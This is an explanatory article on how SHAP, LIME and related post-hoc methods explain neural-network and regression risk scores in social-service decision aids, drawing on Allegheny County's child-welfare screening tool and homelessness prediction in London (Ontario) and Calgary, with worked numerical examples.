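# SHAP, permutation importance and other post-hoc explanations of neural networks in social-service decision aids

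## What is a social-service decision aid, and what does it mean to explain its score?

A social-service decision aid is a computer system that gives staff a score or recommendation about a person or family, but staff make the decision. Agencies use these systems to help choose which reports of child neglect to investigate, which homes to inspect for lead, or whom to offer housing or mental-health support. Each system uses a predictive model, which turns records of past cases into an estimate about a new one. Some of these models are simple enough that a specialist can see how they weigh the records. A few are neural networks, such as the one that London, Ontario, built to predict chronic homelessness, and nobody can read reasons directly from their parameters. Developers therefore add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after training.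 Two such methods, SHAP and permutation importance, assign each piece of information a number, called an attribution, that indicates how much it mattered.

Whether those numbers are useful depends on the decision someone has to make with them. Child welfare screening is one of the best-documented examples.

### One call to a hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. The tool supports decisions on what Pennsylvania calls general protective services referrals. These cover neglect, truancy and parental substance use, and staff may investigate or dismiss them (Allegheny County, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2024). They made up 79 percent of the county's referrals in 2017 (Allegheny County, *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2019).

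Hurley (2018), in *Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?*, followed one hotline call. On November 30, 2016, a preschool teacher reported that a three-year-old had described a man bleeding and shaking on the floor of her home. The teacher had seen on the news that the mother's boyfriend had died there of an overdose. The screener searched the county database and found allegations going back to 2008, including domestic violence and medical neglect, none of them substantiated. The new report did not meet the legal minimum for sending a caseworker. He entered "low risk" and "no safety threat", and without the tool the matter might have ended there.

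He then ran the tool, which returned 19 on a scale from 1 to 20, and he and his supervisor sent the case for investigation. The caseworker who visited found no beds and little furniture, but also food in the fridge and three children who denied having any worries. She could not reach the mother for the next two months. On her seventh call to the mother's treatment centre, she learned that the mother had failed three drug tests, and the agency obtained an emergency order and removed the children. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), investigators and caseworkers never see the score, so it had no direct part in the removal.

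Hurley wrote that nobody could know for certain what in the family's history had produced the 19. Part of the difficulty was that the score could mean different things. In 2016 it came from two models, which *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes. One predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, and the other predicted whether a dismissed family would be the subject of another call. The screener saw only the highest score that any child on the referral received from either model, so the 19 could have been a forecast of removal or of another call, about any of three children. The county dropped the second model in 2018, partly because frequent calls in custody disputes could raise its scores.

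The rules for using the score have also changed. By 2024, screeners no longer saw a number in certain high-score and low-score cases. If the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives at home, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" and defaults to an investigation. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is seven or older, it defaults to dismissal. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. By Allegheny County's count, staff followed 61 percent of the automatic flags to investigate under the earlier rules, between December 2016 and November 2018.

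### What the two errors cost

A false alarm subjects parents and children to an investigation they did not need and takes up hours the caseworker could have spent on another family. A missed case can end in a death. The Irish Examiner's *Can an algorithm tell when kids are in danger?*, a reprint of Hurley's article, describes a 2011 fire that killed two brothers, aged seven and four, whose mother had left them alone while she worked at night. The agency had received numerous calls about the family and dismissed them all. Between 2010 and 2014, staff dismissed eight of 18 calls about children who were later killed or gravely injured by maltreatment.

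In the same years, screeners investigated 48 percent of the families the model scored as lowest risk and dismissed 27 percent of those it scored as highest risk. These figures show that screeners disagreed with the model, but they don't establish that the screeners were wrong.

The model makes both errors too. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, tested a copy of the first version on investigated referrals they had kept out of training. When they flagged the riskiest quarter, they flagged 54 percent of the children who later went into out-of-home care and 20 percent of the others. About 13 percent of investigated children went into care within two years, so of every 1,000 investigated, the model would flag 70 of the 130 who go into care and miss 60. It would also flag 174 of the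 870 who stay at home, which means roughly seven flags in ten concern a child who is not removed. Some of those investigations may still have been justified, since removal is not the only reason to investigate. But someone has to try to tell the 70 from the 174 before anyone visits the family, and an explanation might help.

### What the model computes

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes inputs, such as a parent's jail record or the number of earlier referrals, and returns an estimate. Training runs the formula on old cases and adjusts the weights to bring the estimates as close as possible to a recorded outcome, called the training label. In Allegheny County, the label is whether the child went into out-of-home care within two years. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that this label was chosen because the county can observe removals and because call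 screeners do not decide them, so the staff who see the score are less able to make its prediction come true.

Removal is not the same as harm. Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child experiencing harm, but the records behind it show what the authorities did. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge the concern that such a model may predict the system's response, and they checked the second version against hospital data. Children on high-risk referrals had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital or emergency visit for injury. So the score does track something beyond the agency's own behaviour, though the link was weaker for Black children (1.41) than for other children (1.89).

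The first version was a logistic regression on 71 inputs. It multiplies each input *x* by a weight *b*, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability of removal *p*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₇₁*x*₇₁

If the weight on earlier referrals were 0.4 (an invented figure), each further referral would multiply the odds of removal by about 1.5, whatever else was true of the family. The second version used LASSO, which fits the same kind of weighted sum but sets many weights to exactly zero. It kept 126 of 451 inputs, and the developers published the list. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) still labels the screening score "LASSO", so evidence from Allegheny is about a linear model.

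A neural network chains many weighted sums together. Each unit in the first layer computes its own weighted sum of the inputs and then bends the result, for instance by replacing any negative total with zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results. An invented network with two inputs is enough to show what this does to the weights. Let *r* be the number of earlier referrals, and let *t* be 1 if a parent is in drug treatment and 0 otherwise:

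- unit A = max(0, *r* − 3*t*)
- unit B = max(0, 3*t* − *r*)
- score = A + B

Treatment raises the score from 0 to 3 for a family with no earlier referrals, but lowers it from 4 to 1 for a family with four. Even though we can see every weight, we can't describe the effect of treatment with a single number, because it depends on the number of earlier referrals. A working network can have thousands of weights, and no individual weight has a fixed meaning. In this example, doubling the weights into unit A and halving the weight out of it leaves every score unchanged.

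### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable machine learning for public policy*, distinguish models whose workings a user can follow directly from opaque models that need a post-hoc method. They also distinguish local explanations, which concern one person's score, from global ones, which concern the model's behaviour over many people. In a logistic regression, the weights are the global explanation, and multiplying them by one family's values gives the local one. A neural network needs a separate method for each. In the invented network above, treatment could raise some families' scores by three points and lower others' by three, yet have an average effect near zero over all families.

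People who use a model may not have read it, even if it is readable. Allegheny County's 2024 report summarises interviews in which screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different data to see how the score changed. In effect, they were building a post-hoc explanation by hand, although the county had published the model's inputs.

A post-hoc explanation usually approximates the model, so it can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes the model, regardless of whether the model is right about the world. Amarasinghe and colleagues recall a hospital model that gave low risk scores to pneumonia patients with asthma. An explanation reporting that asthma lowered the score would have been faithful, but relying on it to make treatment decisions would have been dangerous, because those patients routinely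 received more intensive care and the model had no data on that. The opposite failure, a plausible but unfaithful explanation, is harder to notice. For example, an explanation might list earlier referrals and parental drug use, which any caseworker would find sensible, when the network's score depended on something else.

Even a faithful explanation of an accurate model has limits. Chouldechova and colleagues propose an "oracle test", in which we imagine an oracle that perfectly predicts which children will go into care and ask which concerns remain. We would still not know why a given child will be removed, whether help could prevent it, or whether removal was the right thing to predict.

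### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Drawing on more than 100 projects with governments and nonprofits, Amarasinghe and colleagues identify five uses for explanations in public policy.

| Use | User | What the explanation has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Developer | Expose errors in the data or the model |
| Adoption | Agency leadership, regulator or auditor | Show what drives scores overall, in terms a non-specialist understands |
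| Whether to intervene | Caseworker or other front-line staff | Help judge when a particular score is wrong |
| How to intervene | Caseworker or other front-line staff | Point towards the kind of help that fits |
| Recourse | Person affected | Reveal mistakes to dispute and changes that would alter the decision |

An explanation may work for one of these uses but not for another. Suppose the screener in 2016 had seen a short list beside the score of 19, naming the mother's jail record, the fathers' criminal records and the earlier referrals.

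A developer would scan such lists for inputs that the model should not use. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts which police officers will be involved in misconduct or unjustified force. If the training data include a ruling that investigators reach long after an incident, the model has information from the future, and a high attribution for that field reveals the leak. Such lists cannot reveal every error. For example, Allegheny's developers at first allowed siblings from the same referral to appear in both the training data and the test data, which inflated the reported accuracy.

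The list is useful to the screener because it can be compared with the call. The first version of the tool did not use the content of the allegation, so a score built on old records might deserve less weight if the caller had just described a family whose situation had changed. Caseworkers already reason this way. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of their discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm overemphasised history and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match the score. Attributions could confirm or refute the complaint about history in a given case. The Sibyl studies examined whether seeing attributions improves decisions by child welfare staff. The list is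 less useful for choosing a service, since an old jail record does not show what a family needs now.

An auditor looking for racial bias needs to compare scores with outcomes for each racial group. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with a copy of Allegheny's first model. Among investigated children with a score of 20, half of the Black children went into care, compared with 30 percent of the White children, so the same score stood for different risks. Attributions might help to trace the cause of this gap, but they could not have revealed it.

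The mother would need to see the records, in case one of the arrests was someone else's, and to know what she could change, which would not include a past jail term. The Associated Press reported that families and their lawyers in Allegheny are not even allowed to know the scores.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also rated the existing methods, including readable models, for each of the five uses. The top rating required a study showing that the explanations improved the result when real staff did their real task with real data. They found no such study for any of the uses.

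## Where have neural networks been used in social services, and are they needed?

A neural network that forecasts homelessness in London, Ontario, is one of the few in social services with a full public record. The city launched it in August 2020 as Chronic Homelessness Artificial Intelligence, or CHAI. It estimates the probability that a shelter user will be chronically homeless six months later, defined as having spent at least 180 days of the preceding year in a shelter. Cities Today reported that 312 people in London were chronically homeless in July 2020. Matt Ross, who managed the city's AI work, says in Govlaunch's *London, ON uses AI to fight chronic homelessness* that a chronically homeless client spends 534 days in shelters on average, compared with 45 for a client who never becomes chronically homeless.

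### London's network

In *Interpretable Machine Learning Approaches to Prediction of Chronic Homelessness* (2020), VanBerlo, Ross and colleagues built the model from about four years of data on 6,521 people. The data came from HIFIS, a federal case-management database that London's homeless services share. They made a record for each person at 30-day intervals, containing what the agencies knew on that date, and labelled it positive if the person met the definition of chronic homelessness six months later. This gave about 110,000 records, of which 6.56 percent were positive.

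The network has two parts. A recurrent network processes the past six months of service use in order, including shelter nights, days of case management and the number of times a shelter turned the person away, and carries information from each month to the next. It passes its result to a feed-forward network, the layered kind described in the previous section, which also receives data not recorded as a monthly series, such as age, income, medical diagnoses and total shelter stays. The feed-forward network returns a probability, and the system flags anyone above 0.5.

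London's homelessness staff considered a missed case worse than a false alarm, and the developers built that preference into the training. Recall, *R*, is the share of positive records that the model flags. Precision, *P*, is the share of flagged records that are positive. The developers trained the network to maximise a weighted average of the two:

*F* = 1 / (0.82/*R* + 0.18/*P*)

Recall counts 4.5 times as much as precision here, so training favors finding more of the people at risk, even if that means some false alarms.

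### How LIME explained the scores

To explain the network's scores, the team used LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations. The idea behind it is that a curved function looks nearly straight over a short distance. For one client's score, the procedure is:

1. Make many copies of the client's record and alter some of the inputs in each.
2. Run every copy through the network and note the score.
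3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the real record.
4. Fit a simple model to these scores, so that an error on a close copy costs more than an error on a distant one.
5. Report the simple model's coefficients as the attributions.

If *zᵢ* is an altered copy, *f*(*zᵢ*) the network's score for it and *πᵢ* its closeness weight, London's version finds the coefficients *b* that minimise

Σ *πᵢ* (*f*(*zᵢ*) − *b*₀ − *b*·*zᵢ*)² + *λ*‖*b*‖²

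The last term penalises large coefficients, which makes this a ridge regression.

We can test this on the invented network from the previous section, whose score depended on the number of earlier referrals and on whether a parent was in drug treatment. A family with four referrals and no treatment scores 4. The score becomes 5 with one more referral, 1 with treatment, and 2 with both. Ignoring the penalty and the closeness weights, a weighted sum fits these four scores exactly, with +1 for a referral and −3 for treatment. A family with no referrals and no treatment scores 0, and the same changes give 1, 3 and 2. The best-fitting sum now gives +2 for treatment and zero for a referral, even though a first referral would raise this family's score by one point. The referral gets zero because it raises the score by one point without treatment and lowers it by one point with treatment, and the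 fit averages the two.

VanBerlo and colleagues explain that a narrow neighbourhood gives local but unstable explanations, so similar records can receive different ones, while a very wide neighbourhood gives explanations that describe the whole model instead of the client. They tried several widths and kept the software's default, 0.75 times the square root of the number of inputs. They also sorted each numerical input into four bins, which is why the explanations contain entries such as "age over 52" instead of a weight per year. Because more copies make the result more stable, they used 40,000 per client. Each explanation took about 8.4 seconds on their hardware, and they were not willing to accept a longer wait in daily use.

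During development, the team used the explanations to check that no prediction depended on a single demographic input. They also dropped categorical inputs, such as medications, that never appeared in an explanation, and reviewed examples with the city's homelessness staff to look for bizarre correlations. Amarasinghe and colleagues call this kind of use debugging. For a global explanation, the team ran a companion procedure called submodular pick, which selects a varied set of local explanations and combines them. The most prominent input was the number of shelter nights in the latest 30 days. Prominence in these explanations does not by itself show that an input causes homelessness.

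The 2020 paper used only LIME, because LIME already met the service providers' requirements, and named SHAP as something to explore later. It therefore has no other attributions to compare with LIME's.

### London after the launch

A few weeks after the launch, Ross told Govlaunch that caseworkers were starting to learn how to use the model and that a few shelters had already adopted it. The report they received gave a client's risk and the inputs behind it. He expected to wait about a year for good data on whether early help worked. VanBerlo and colleagues (2021) had proposed a randomised trial to measure how much the predictions increased preventive help.

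In mid-2023, Global News reported that the tool had been working in the background since 2020. The city had spent about $57,000 on it and was paying roughly $1,100 a month. Kevin Dickens, a deputy city manager, said that the number of homeless people had doubled since the launch and that the city now had a large unsheltered population that "simply did not exist when this tool was conceived". A vendor retrains the model every year, which may help it keep up with changes inside the shelters, but retraining cannot add people who never enter a shelter. Jacqueline Thompson, who runs a charity for low-income families in the city, objected that the data leave out families who share overcrowded homes. The developers had acknowledged a similar limit, since their label does not count nights spent outdoors or on someone's couch. It is unclear whether London still uses the tool in 2026.

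### Ottawa, Albany and the tools that are not networks

Ottawa is developing a similar system with Carleton University. Mitacs, a Canadian research funder, says the system is meant to predict, six months ahead, how many nights a person will spend in a shelter, and to explain its predictions. Lynde-Smith writes in *Using AI to Address and Prevent Chronic Homelessness in Ottawa* that the researchers are considering outside conditions such as weather, unemployment and inflation, and that the tool could rank everyone in the shelters' database by risk. The personal inputs include age, gender, citizenship and whether someone is Indigenous, according to CTV News' *Ottawa latest city to turn to AI to predict chronic homelessness*. The university and the funder describe the system as machine learning but don't name the type of model, so it should not be counted as a neural network yet.

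In *Predictive Modeling of Homeless Service Assignment*, Rahman and Chelmis (2025) of the University at Albany used a neural network and the records of 6,011 chronically homeless people in New York State's Capital Region to predict which of nine services, such as a day shelter or permanent housing, each person would receive next. The network was right 83.2 percent of the time, compared with 73.8 percent for a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) and 69.1 percent for logistic regression. Most of this large gap probably comes from using the order in which people received services, because two ordinary recurrent networks reached about 80 percent, while a plain feed-forward one reached 71.4 percent, less than the random forest.

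Rahman and Chelmis's model predicts assignments, which is not the same as recommending them. They conclude that it largely replicates existing decisions, and the data do not record which services had room, so it may have learnt where beds were free as well as what people needed. They tested it on past records and present it as a foundation for later systems. It would also be hard to explain, because an earlier step converts each service and personal characteristic into a short list of learned numbers before the final network sees a person's history. An attribution for one of those numbers would mean nothing to a caseworker unless someone traced it back to the original records.

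Outside homelessness, Sweden's public employment service has used a neural network to assess jobseekers. But many of the best-known tools are simpler. Colorado's and Allegheny County's child welfare tools are both LASSO regressions. *The Allegheny Homelessness Tool*, a poster from CSDA, a research centre at Auckland University of Technology, reports that the county's tool for housing decisions also uses LASSO logistic regression. Chapin Hall's *New Method for Interpreting a Predictive Analytic Model in Child Welfare Shows Promise* applies SHAP to a random forest rather than a neural network. The model used 29 inputs to predict which young people in Illinois would run away within 90 days of entering care.

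### Did London need a network?

VanBerlo and colleagues compared their network with logistic regression and a random forest on the same monthly records, and retrained the network with two more standard training objectives. The table gives percentages averaged over ten test periods. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive record scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. F1 is an equally weighted average of recall and precision.

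| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, as adopted | 92.1 | 65.1 | 76.3 | 97.6 |
| Network, standard objective with extra weight on positive records | 93.5 | 63.8 | 75.8 | 99.1 |
| Network, standard objective | 77.3 | 84.6 | 80.7 | 99.1 |
| Logistic regression | 93.2 | 61.7 | 74.2 | 98.9 |
| Random forest | 74.0 | 87.2 | 80.0 | 99.1 |

About 656 of every 10,000 records are positive. At these rates, the adopted network would find 604 of them and raise 324 false alarms, while logistic regression would find 611 and raise 380. The network would therefore raise 56 fewer false alarms but miss seven more people. London's staff might reasonably prefer that, but the difference is small, and precision varied by two or three points between test periods.

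The random forest would find only 485 people, with 71 false alarms, but these figures depend on the cut-off. A lower one would have raised its recall and reduced its precision somewhat. The forest's AUC was higher than the adopted network's, so it was better overall at ranking positive records above negative ones. The table gives results at only one cut-off for each model, so we can't tell whether the forest would have beaten the network at a lower one. The training objective also affected recall and precision, far more than the type of model did. With the standard objective, the network behaved much like the forest, and with extra weight on positive records, it behaved much like logistic regression.

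VanBerlo and colleagues nevertheless credit the network with "performance metric superiority" over the interpretable methods in earlier homelessness research. Their table supports the weaker claim that the network balanced recall and precision the way London wanted.

The models perform similarly partly because of how the label is defined. The forecast looks six months ahead, but the definition counts shelter nights over a full year, so about half of the nights that decide the label are already in the database. Someone who has slept in a shelter every night for the past six months will meet the definition whatever happens next. Much of the forecast therefore depends on a count of recent nights, which logistic regression can use well. When the team removed the monthly history and kept only running totals, the precision of both models fell below 40 percent. That test used a differently arranged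 dataset, so the comparison is rough, but the monthly history seems to have mattered more than the choice of model.

### Calgary's two-condition rule

*Predicting Chronic Homelessness* (Messier, John and Malik, 2021) examined how well a count of nights spent in a shelter could, by itself, predict chronic homelessness. It used records of 18,398 people at the Calgary Drop-In Centre, a large shelter, of whom 1,549 became chronically homeless under the federal definition. It compared three tests based on a person's first 90 days: a logistic regression on age and nights slept there, a neural network on ten inputs, and a rule that flagged anyone who had slept there on at least 67 of the 90 days.

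| Test | Chronic clients found | Other clients flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 490 | 270 | 64.5% |
| Neural network | 546 | 296 | 64.8% |
| 67 nights or more | 1,526 | 982 | 60.8% |

The count found almost three times as many chronic clients as the network, with slightly lower precision. This is surprising, and may be due more to the network than to the count. Roughly 61 percent of people above 67 nights became chronic, so a network given the same count and trained for accuracy should have flagged most of them too. Messier and colleagues say they used a fairly standard design and did not explore other ways to improve it. A better-trained network would probably have closed the gap.

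Their other argument applies regardless of the network's quality. A false alarm about someone who spends 179 days in a shelter counts the same in these tables as a false alarm about someone who stays one night, although the first person plainly needs housing. They found that the two tests flagged people with similar histories. The median client stayed 394 nights in total among those flagged by the network and 362 among those flagged by the count.

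John and Messier (2022), in *A Rule Search Framework for the Early Identification of Chronic Emergency Homeless Shelter Clients*, used a computer to search for the best short rule. The search tried combinations of lower and upper limits on counts and scored each combination by precision and recall. For a 60-day window, the resulting rule flags clients who have slept in the shelter at least 54 times and had at most ten counselling sessions. (Messier's slides give the session limit as 11.) Staff can run this rule as a database query before a monthly housing meeting, then discuss each person on the list.

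Messier, in *Is Artificial Intelligence the Right Tool for Preventing Homelessness?*, tells shelter managers that such rules perform about as well as deep neural networks on this problem, and reports a precision of 71 percent and a recall of 77 percent. Those figures come from applying the rule to the shelter's whole population, including the clients whose data the computer used to derive it. Many of these people leave quickly and are easy to rule out, and the rest get a new chance of being flagged every month. On held-out clients who were still using the shelter after 60 days, precision was 61 percent and recall 47 percent. The comparison with neural networks relies on published results from London, where the definition and forecast period were somewhat different. None of these studies tested the Calgary rule and the London network on the same clients.

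The rule is still useful, and anyone who reads it can see that an eleventh counselling session takes a client off the list. John and Messier think this makes sense, because counselling tends to involve people who are actively trying to leave, while many long-term users "fly under the radar". A caseworker might answer that a person who keeps asking for help should not lose priority. Because the rule is readable, they can have that argument without a data scientist. With London's network, they would first need to know whether the explanation described the model correctly.

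Using a short rule meant missing more chronic clients. With a 90-day window, a longer set of rules found 68 percent of them at 63 percent precision. The single two-condition rule that John and Messier preferred found 53 percent at 74 percent precision. They accepted this partly because monthly reviews would catch some of the people the rule missed at first. In a 2022 article for shelter staff, Messier also cautions that although anyone can apply the rules, a machine learning expert has to run the search that finds them.

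### Rudin's case for readable models, and the replies

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the general argument against London's approach. Her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, disputes the assumption that accuracy requires an opaque model. She finds that well-built readable models usually perform about as well as complex ones when the inputs are already meaningful, such as a count of nights or a person's age. She attributes this to most datasets allowing a great many different models with nearly the same accuracy, some of which are likely to be simple, and London's close results are consistent with that explanation.

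She also argues that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it always matched the model, the agency could use the explanation and discard the network. If it matches in 90 percent of cases, staff cannot know whether the case in front of them is among the other 10 percent. Staff must also combine the score with facts that are not in the database, so they need to know which facts the score already reflects. She proposes that nobody use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs as well.

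A post-hoc explanation is a summary, and a summary can leave things out without misleading anyone. A caseworker who wants to know whether old records drove a score does not need an exact copy of the network, but someone must have checked that the summary is right about the influence of those records.

Given the evidence since 2019, an agency can no longer assume that a readable model will be as accurate as the best neural network. In January 2025, Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, outperformed the best earlier methods, including tuned tree models, on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Many agencies hold datasets of about that size. The Albany results suggest that networks can also gain from the order of events, which a simple rule ignores. But an agency can't assume that a network will be more accurate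 either, because it may add little where one input dominates, as shelter nights do in London and Calgary.

Rudin's distinction is harder to apply than it looks, because a model can have a simple form and still be too large to read. The child welfare model in the Sibyl studies is a linear regression with 461 inputs. All its weights are visible, but no screener could take them in during a call, so the researchers built displays to show which inputs had contributed most. John and Messier argue that even an ordinary logistic regression is largely opaque to anyone without advanced mathematics. A large linear model still has an advantage over a network, because its weights give each input's contribution exactly, even if the display may show only the top ten.

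## How does SHAP divide a neural network's score among its inputs?

Unlike a linear model's weights, a neural network's weights do not show how much each input contributed to a score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides the score using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a group's earnings among its members. In SHAP, the members are the inputs, and the earnings are the difference between a client's score and a reference score.

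We can work through the rule by hand with a small invented network that estimates a client's probability of chronic homelessness from two yes/no inputs. S means that the client has spent many recent nights in a shelter, and N means that the client has no housing subsidy.

| | Has a subsidy | No subsidy (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Few recent nights | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Many recent nights (S) | 0.30 | 0.80 |

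### Revealing the inputs one at a time

A client with both S and N scores 0.80, compared with 0.10 for a client with neither. If we switch on S first, the score rises from 0.10 to 0.30, and switching on N then raises it to 0.80, so S adds 0.20 and N adds 0.50. In the opposite order, N adds 0.10 and S adds 0.60. SHAP averages over both orders because there is no reason to prefer one. S gets (0.20 + 0.60)/2 = 0.40, and N gets (0.50 + 0.10)/2 = 0.30.

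For any number of inputs, the SHAP value of input *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ over *K* of [ |*K*|! (*d* − |*K*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*K* with *i*) − *v*(*K*) ]

- *d* is the number of inputs.
- *K* is a set of inputs that we have already revealed. The sum runs over every set that leaves out *i*, including the empty set, and |*K*| is the number of inputs in the set.
- *v*(*K*) is the network's output when it knows only the inputs in *K*, so the second bracket is the change in output when *i* joins them.
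- The first bracket is a weight. It equals the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of *K* come before *i*. (The exclamation mark is a factorial: 3! = 3 × 2 × 1.)

With three inputs, the weight is 1/3 when *i* comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and, when it comes second, 1/6 for each of the two inputs that could come before it.

In our example, the average hides the combined effect of S and N. S adds 0.20 by itself and N adds 0.10, so the other 0.40 appears only when both are present, and SHAP gives half of it to each. A caseworker who sees "shelter nights 0.40, no subsidy 0.30" can't tell that more than half of the difference comes from the combination. If we gave the network the same client with a subsidy, the output would fall by 0.50, from 0.80 to 0.30, which is more than the 0.30 SHAP assigns to "no subsidy". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature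 Attribution*, describe an extension called the Shapley-Taylor index, which assigns separate values to groups of inputs. For this client, it would assign 0.20 to S, 0.10 to N and 0.40 to the pair.

### What the formula guarantees

SHAP values always add up to the client's score minus the reference score. In this example, 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.80 − 0.10. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. Because of it, a bar chart of SHAP values can start at the reference score and end exactly at the client's score. LIME, the method London used, does not guarantee local accuracy.

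SHAP values have two further properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent input gets a value of zero. With a single reference client, this applies to any input on which the client being explained matches the reference. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, the input's SHAP value cannot fall. For example, if retraining raised the output for clients with both S and N from 0.80 to 0.90, the values of S and N would rise to 0.45 and 0.35 respectively.

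According to Lundberg and Lee's theorem, only Shapley's formula has all three properties among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a longer proof that also lists a restricted form of symmetry as a condition. Ordinary symmetry requires two inputs to get the same value if they have the same effect in every combination.

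The theorem takes *v* as given, but a network cannot run with an input missing, so someone has to decide what it receives in place of an unknown value. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that the available choices give such different results that the uniqueness theorem becomes meaningless. This seems right as a reply to anyone who calls one set of SHAP values the only correct one, but the theorem still determines how to share out the difference once the choice has been made.

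Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people find this way of sharing natural. They told online participants a story about three men who scored 5, 4 and 0 and together earned $5, a dollar for each point of the highest score. Shapley's rule gives the men $3, $2 and nothing. The participants' answers to this and a similar puzzle agreed with SHAP much more than with the rival methods. Unlike a caseworker looking at a network's score, though, the participants knew exactly how the payoff was calculated.

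### One client, two correct answers

The calculation above replaced unknown inputs with zeros. Developers more often use background data, a set of reference cases. To find *v*(*K*), the software keeps the client's values for the inputs in *K*, copies the remaining values from a background case, and runs the network. It does this for every background case and averages the outputs.

Suppose the background contains the four combinations of S and N in equal numbers. With nothing revealed, the average output is 0.35. Revealing only S raises it to 0.55, the average of 0.30 and 0.80, and revealing only N raises it to 0.50. S therefore adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, while N adds 0.15 or 0.25. The SHAP values are now 0.25 for S and 0.20 for N, and they add up to 0.80 − 0.35.

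Merrick and Taly (2019) prove in *The Explanation Game* that SHAP values computed with background data are the average of the values we would get by comparing the client with each background case separately.

| Reference client | Reference score | S | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| S alone | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| N alone | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

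The first row of this table is the all-zero answer, and the last row is the background answer. Both are correct. The first row explains why this client scores 0.80 when someone with few shelter nights and a subsidy scores 0.10. The last row explains why the client scores 0.45 above the average of the four kinds of client. S and N get less in the last row because some of the reference clients have the same values for them, and an input that two clients share can't explain a difference between their scores.

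An all-zero reference has a weakness because the meaning of zero can depend on an arbitrary coding choice. If the developer had recorded "has a subsidy" as 1 instead of "has no subsidy", the all-zero client would have few nights and no subsidy. The same network would then give the same client 0.60 for S and nothing for N. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which being male contributes nothing to a man's prediction when the model codes men as 0, but contributes −10 when an equivalent model codes them as 1.

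Background data avoid that problem but can completely hide an input's influence. In a shelter database where nobody has a subsidy, every background case matches our client on N. If half of those cases have many shelter nights, S gets 0.30 and N gets zero, although the network depends heavily on N. The explanation accurately compares this client with the others in the database, but a caseworker could easily read it as evidence that subsidies don't affect the network's score.

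Averaging can also cancel out large contributions in opposite directions. Merrick and Taly explained one prediction, of 210 rentals, from a tree model of hourly bicycle rentals. The time of day had an average SHAP value of only 3, even though it had the largest value of any input in more than 60 percent of the individual comparisons with background hours. It raised the prediction relative to some of those hours and lowered it relative to others.

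They recommend choosing the background to fit the question. They compared two backgrounds for a rejected loan applicant, who was also scored by a tree model. Credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had a value of 0.00 after rounding when the background was all applicants. When it was accepted applicants only, the values were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, out of a total difference of about 0.23 in the predicted probability of default. An applicant who wants to know why others were accepted needs the second comparison. In a housing service, a caseworker who wants to know why one client ranks above a group of others could use that group as the background. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of restricted background among eight versions of SHAP, which differ only in how they fill in unknown inputs.

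All the calculations above use marginal SHAP, which copies background values regardless of whether they fit the client's known ones. Conditional SHAP takes that fit into account, so it gives different SHAP values when inputs are related.

### Probability, log-odds or a flag

The developer must also choose which output to explain. Many networks compute log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and convert them into a probability *p* in the last step. SHAP can divide the log-odds, the probability, or the yes/no flag that staff see.

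For our client and the all-zero reference, the log-odds version gives 2.06 for S and 1.52 for N, almost the same proportions as for the probability. But suppose the system flags anyone whose probability is above 0.5, as London's does. Only a client with both inputs is flagged, so the SHAP values for the flag are 0.5 each, even though S contributed more to the probability.

The sign can also change. In another hypothetical network, case management raises the estimated risk from 0.01 to 0.05 for clients with few shelter nights and lowers it from 0.60 to 0.50 for clients with many. For a client with many nights and case management, compared with someone who has neither, case management gets −0.03 on the probability scale and +0.62 on the log-odds scale. The signs differ because the rise from 0.01 to 0.05 is small in probability but multiplies the odds by about five. Kumar and Chandran (2021),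 in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found such disagreements in logit and probit models, which are much simpler than networks. Both the signs and the most important input could depend on whether they explained the probability, the log-odds or the final decision.

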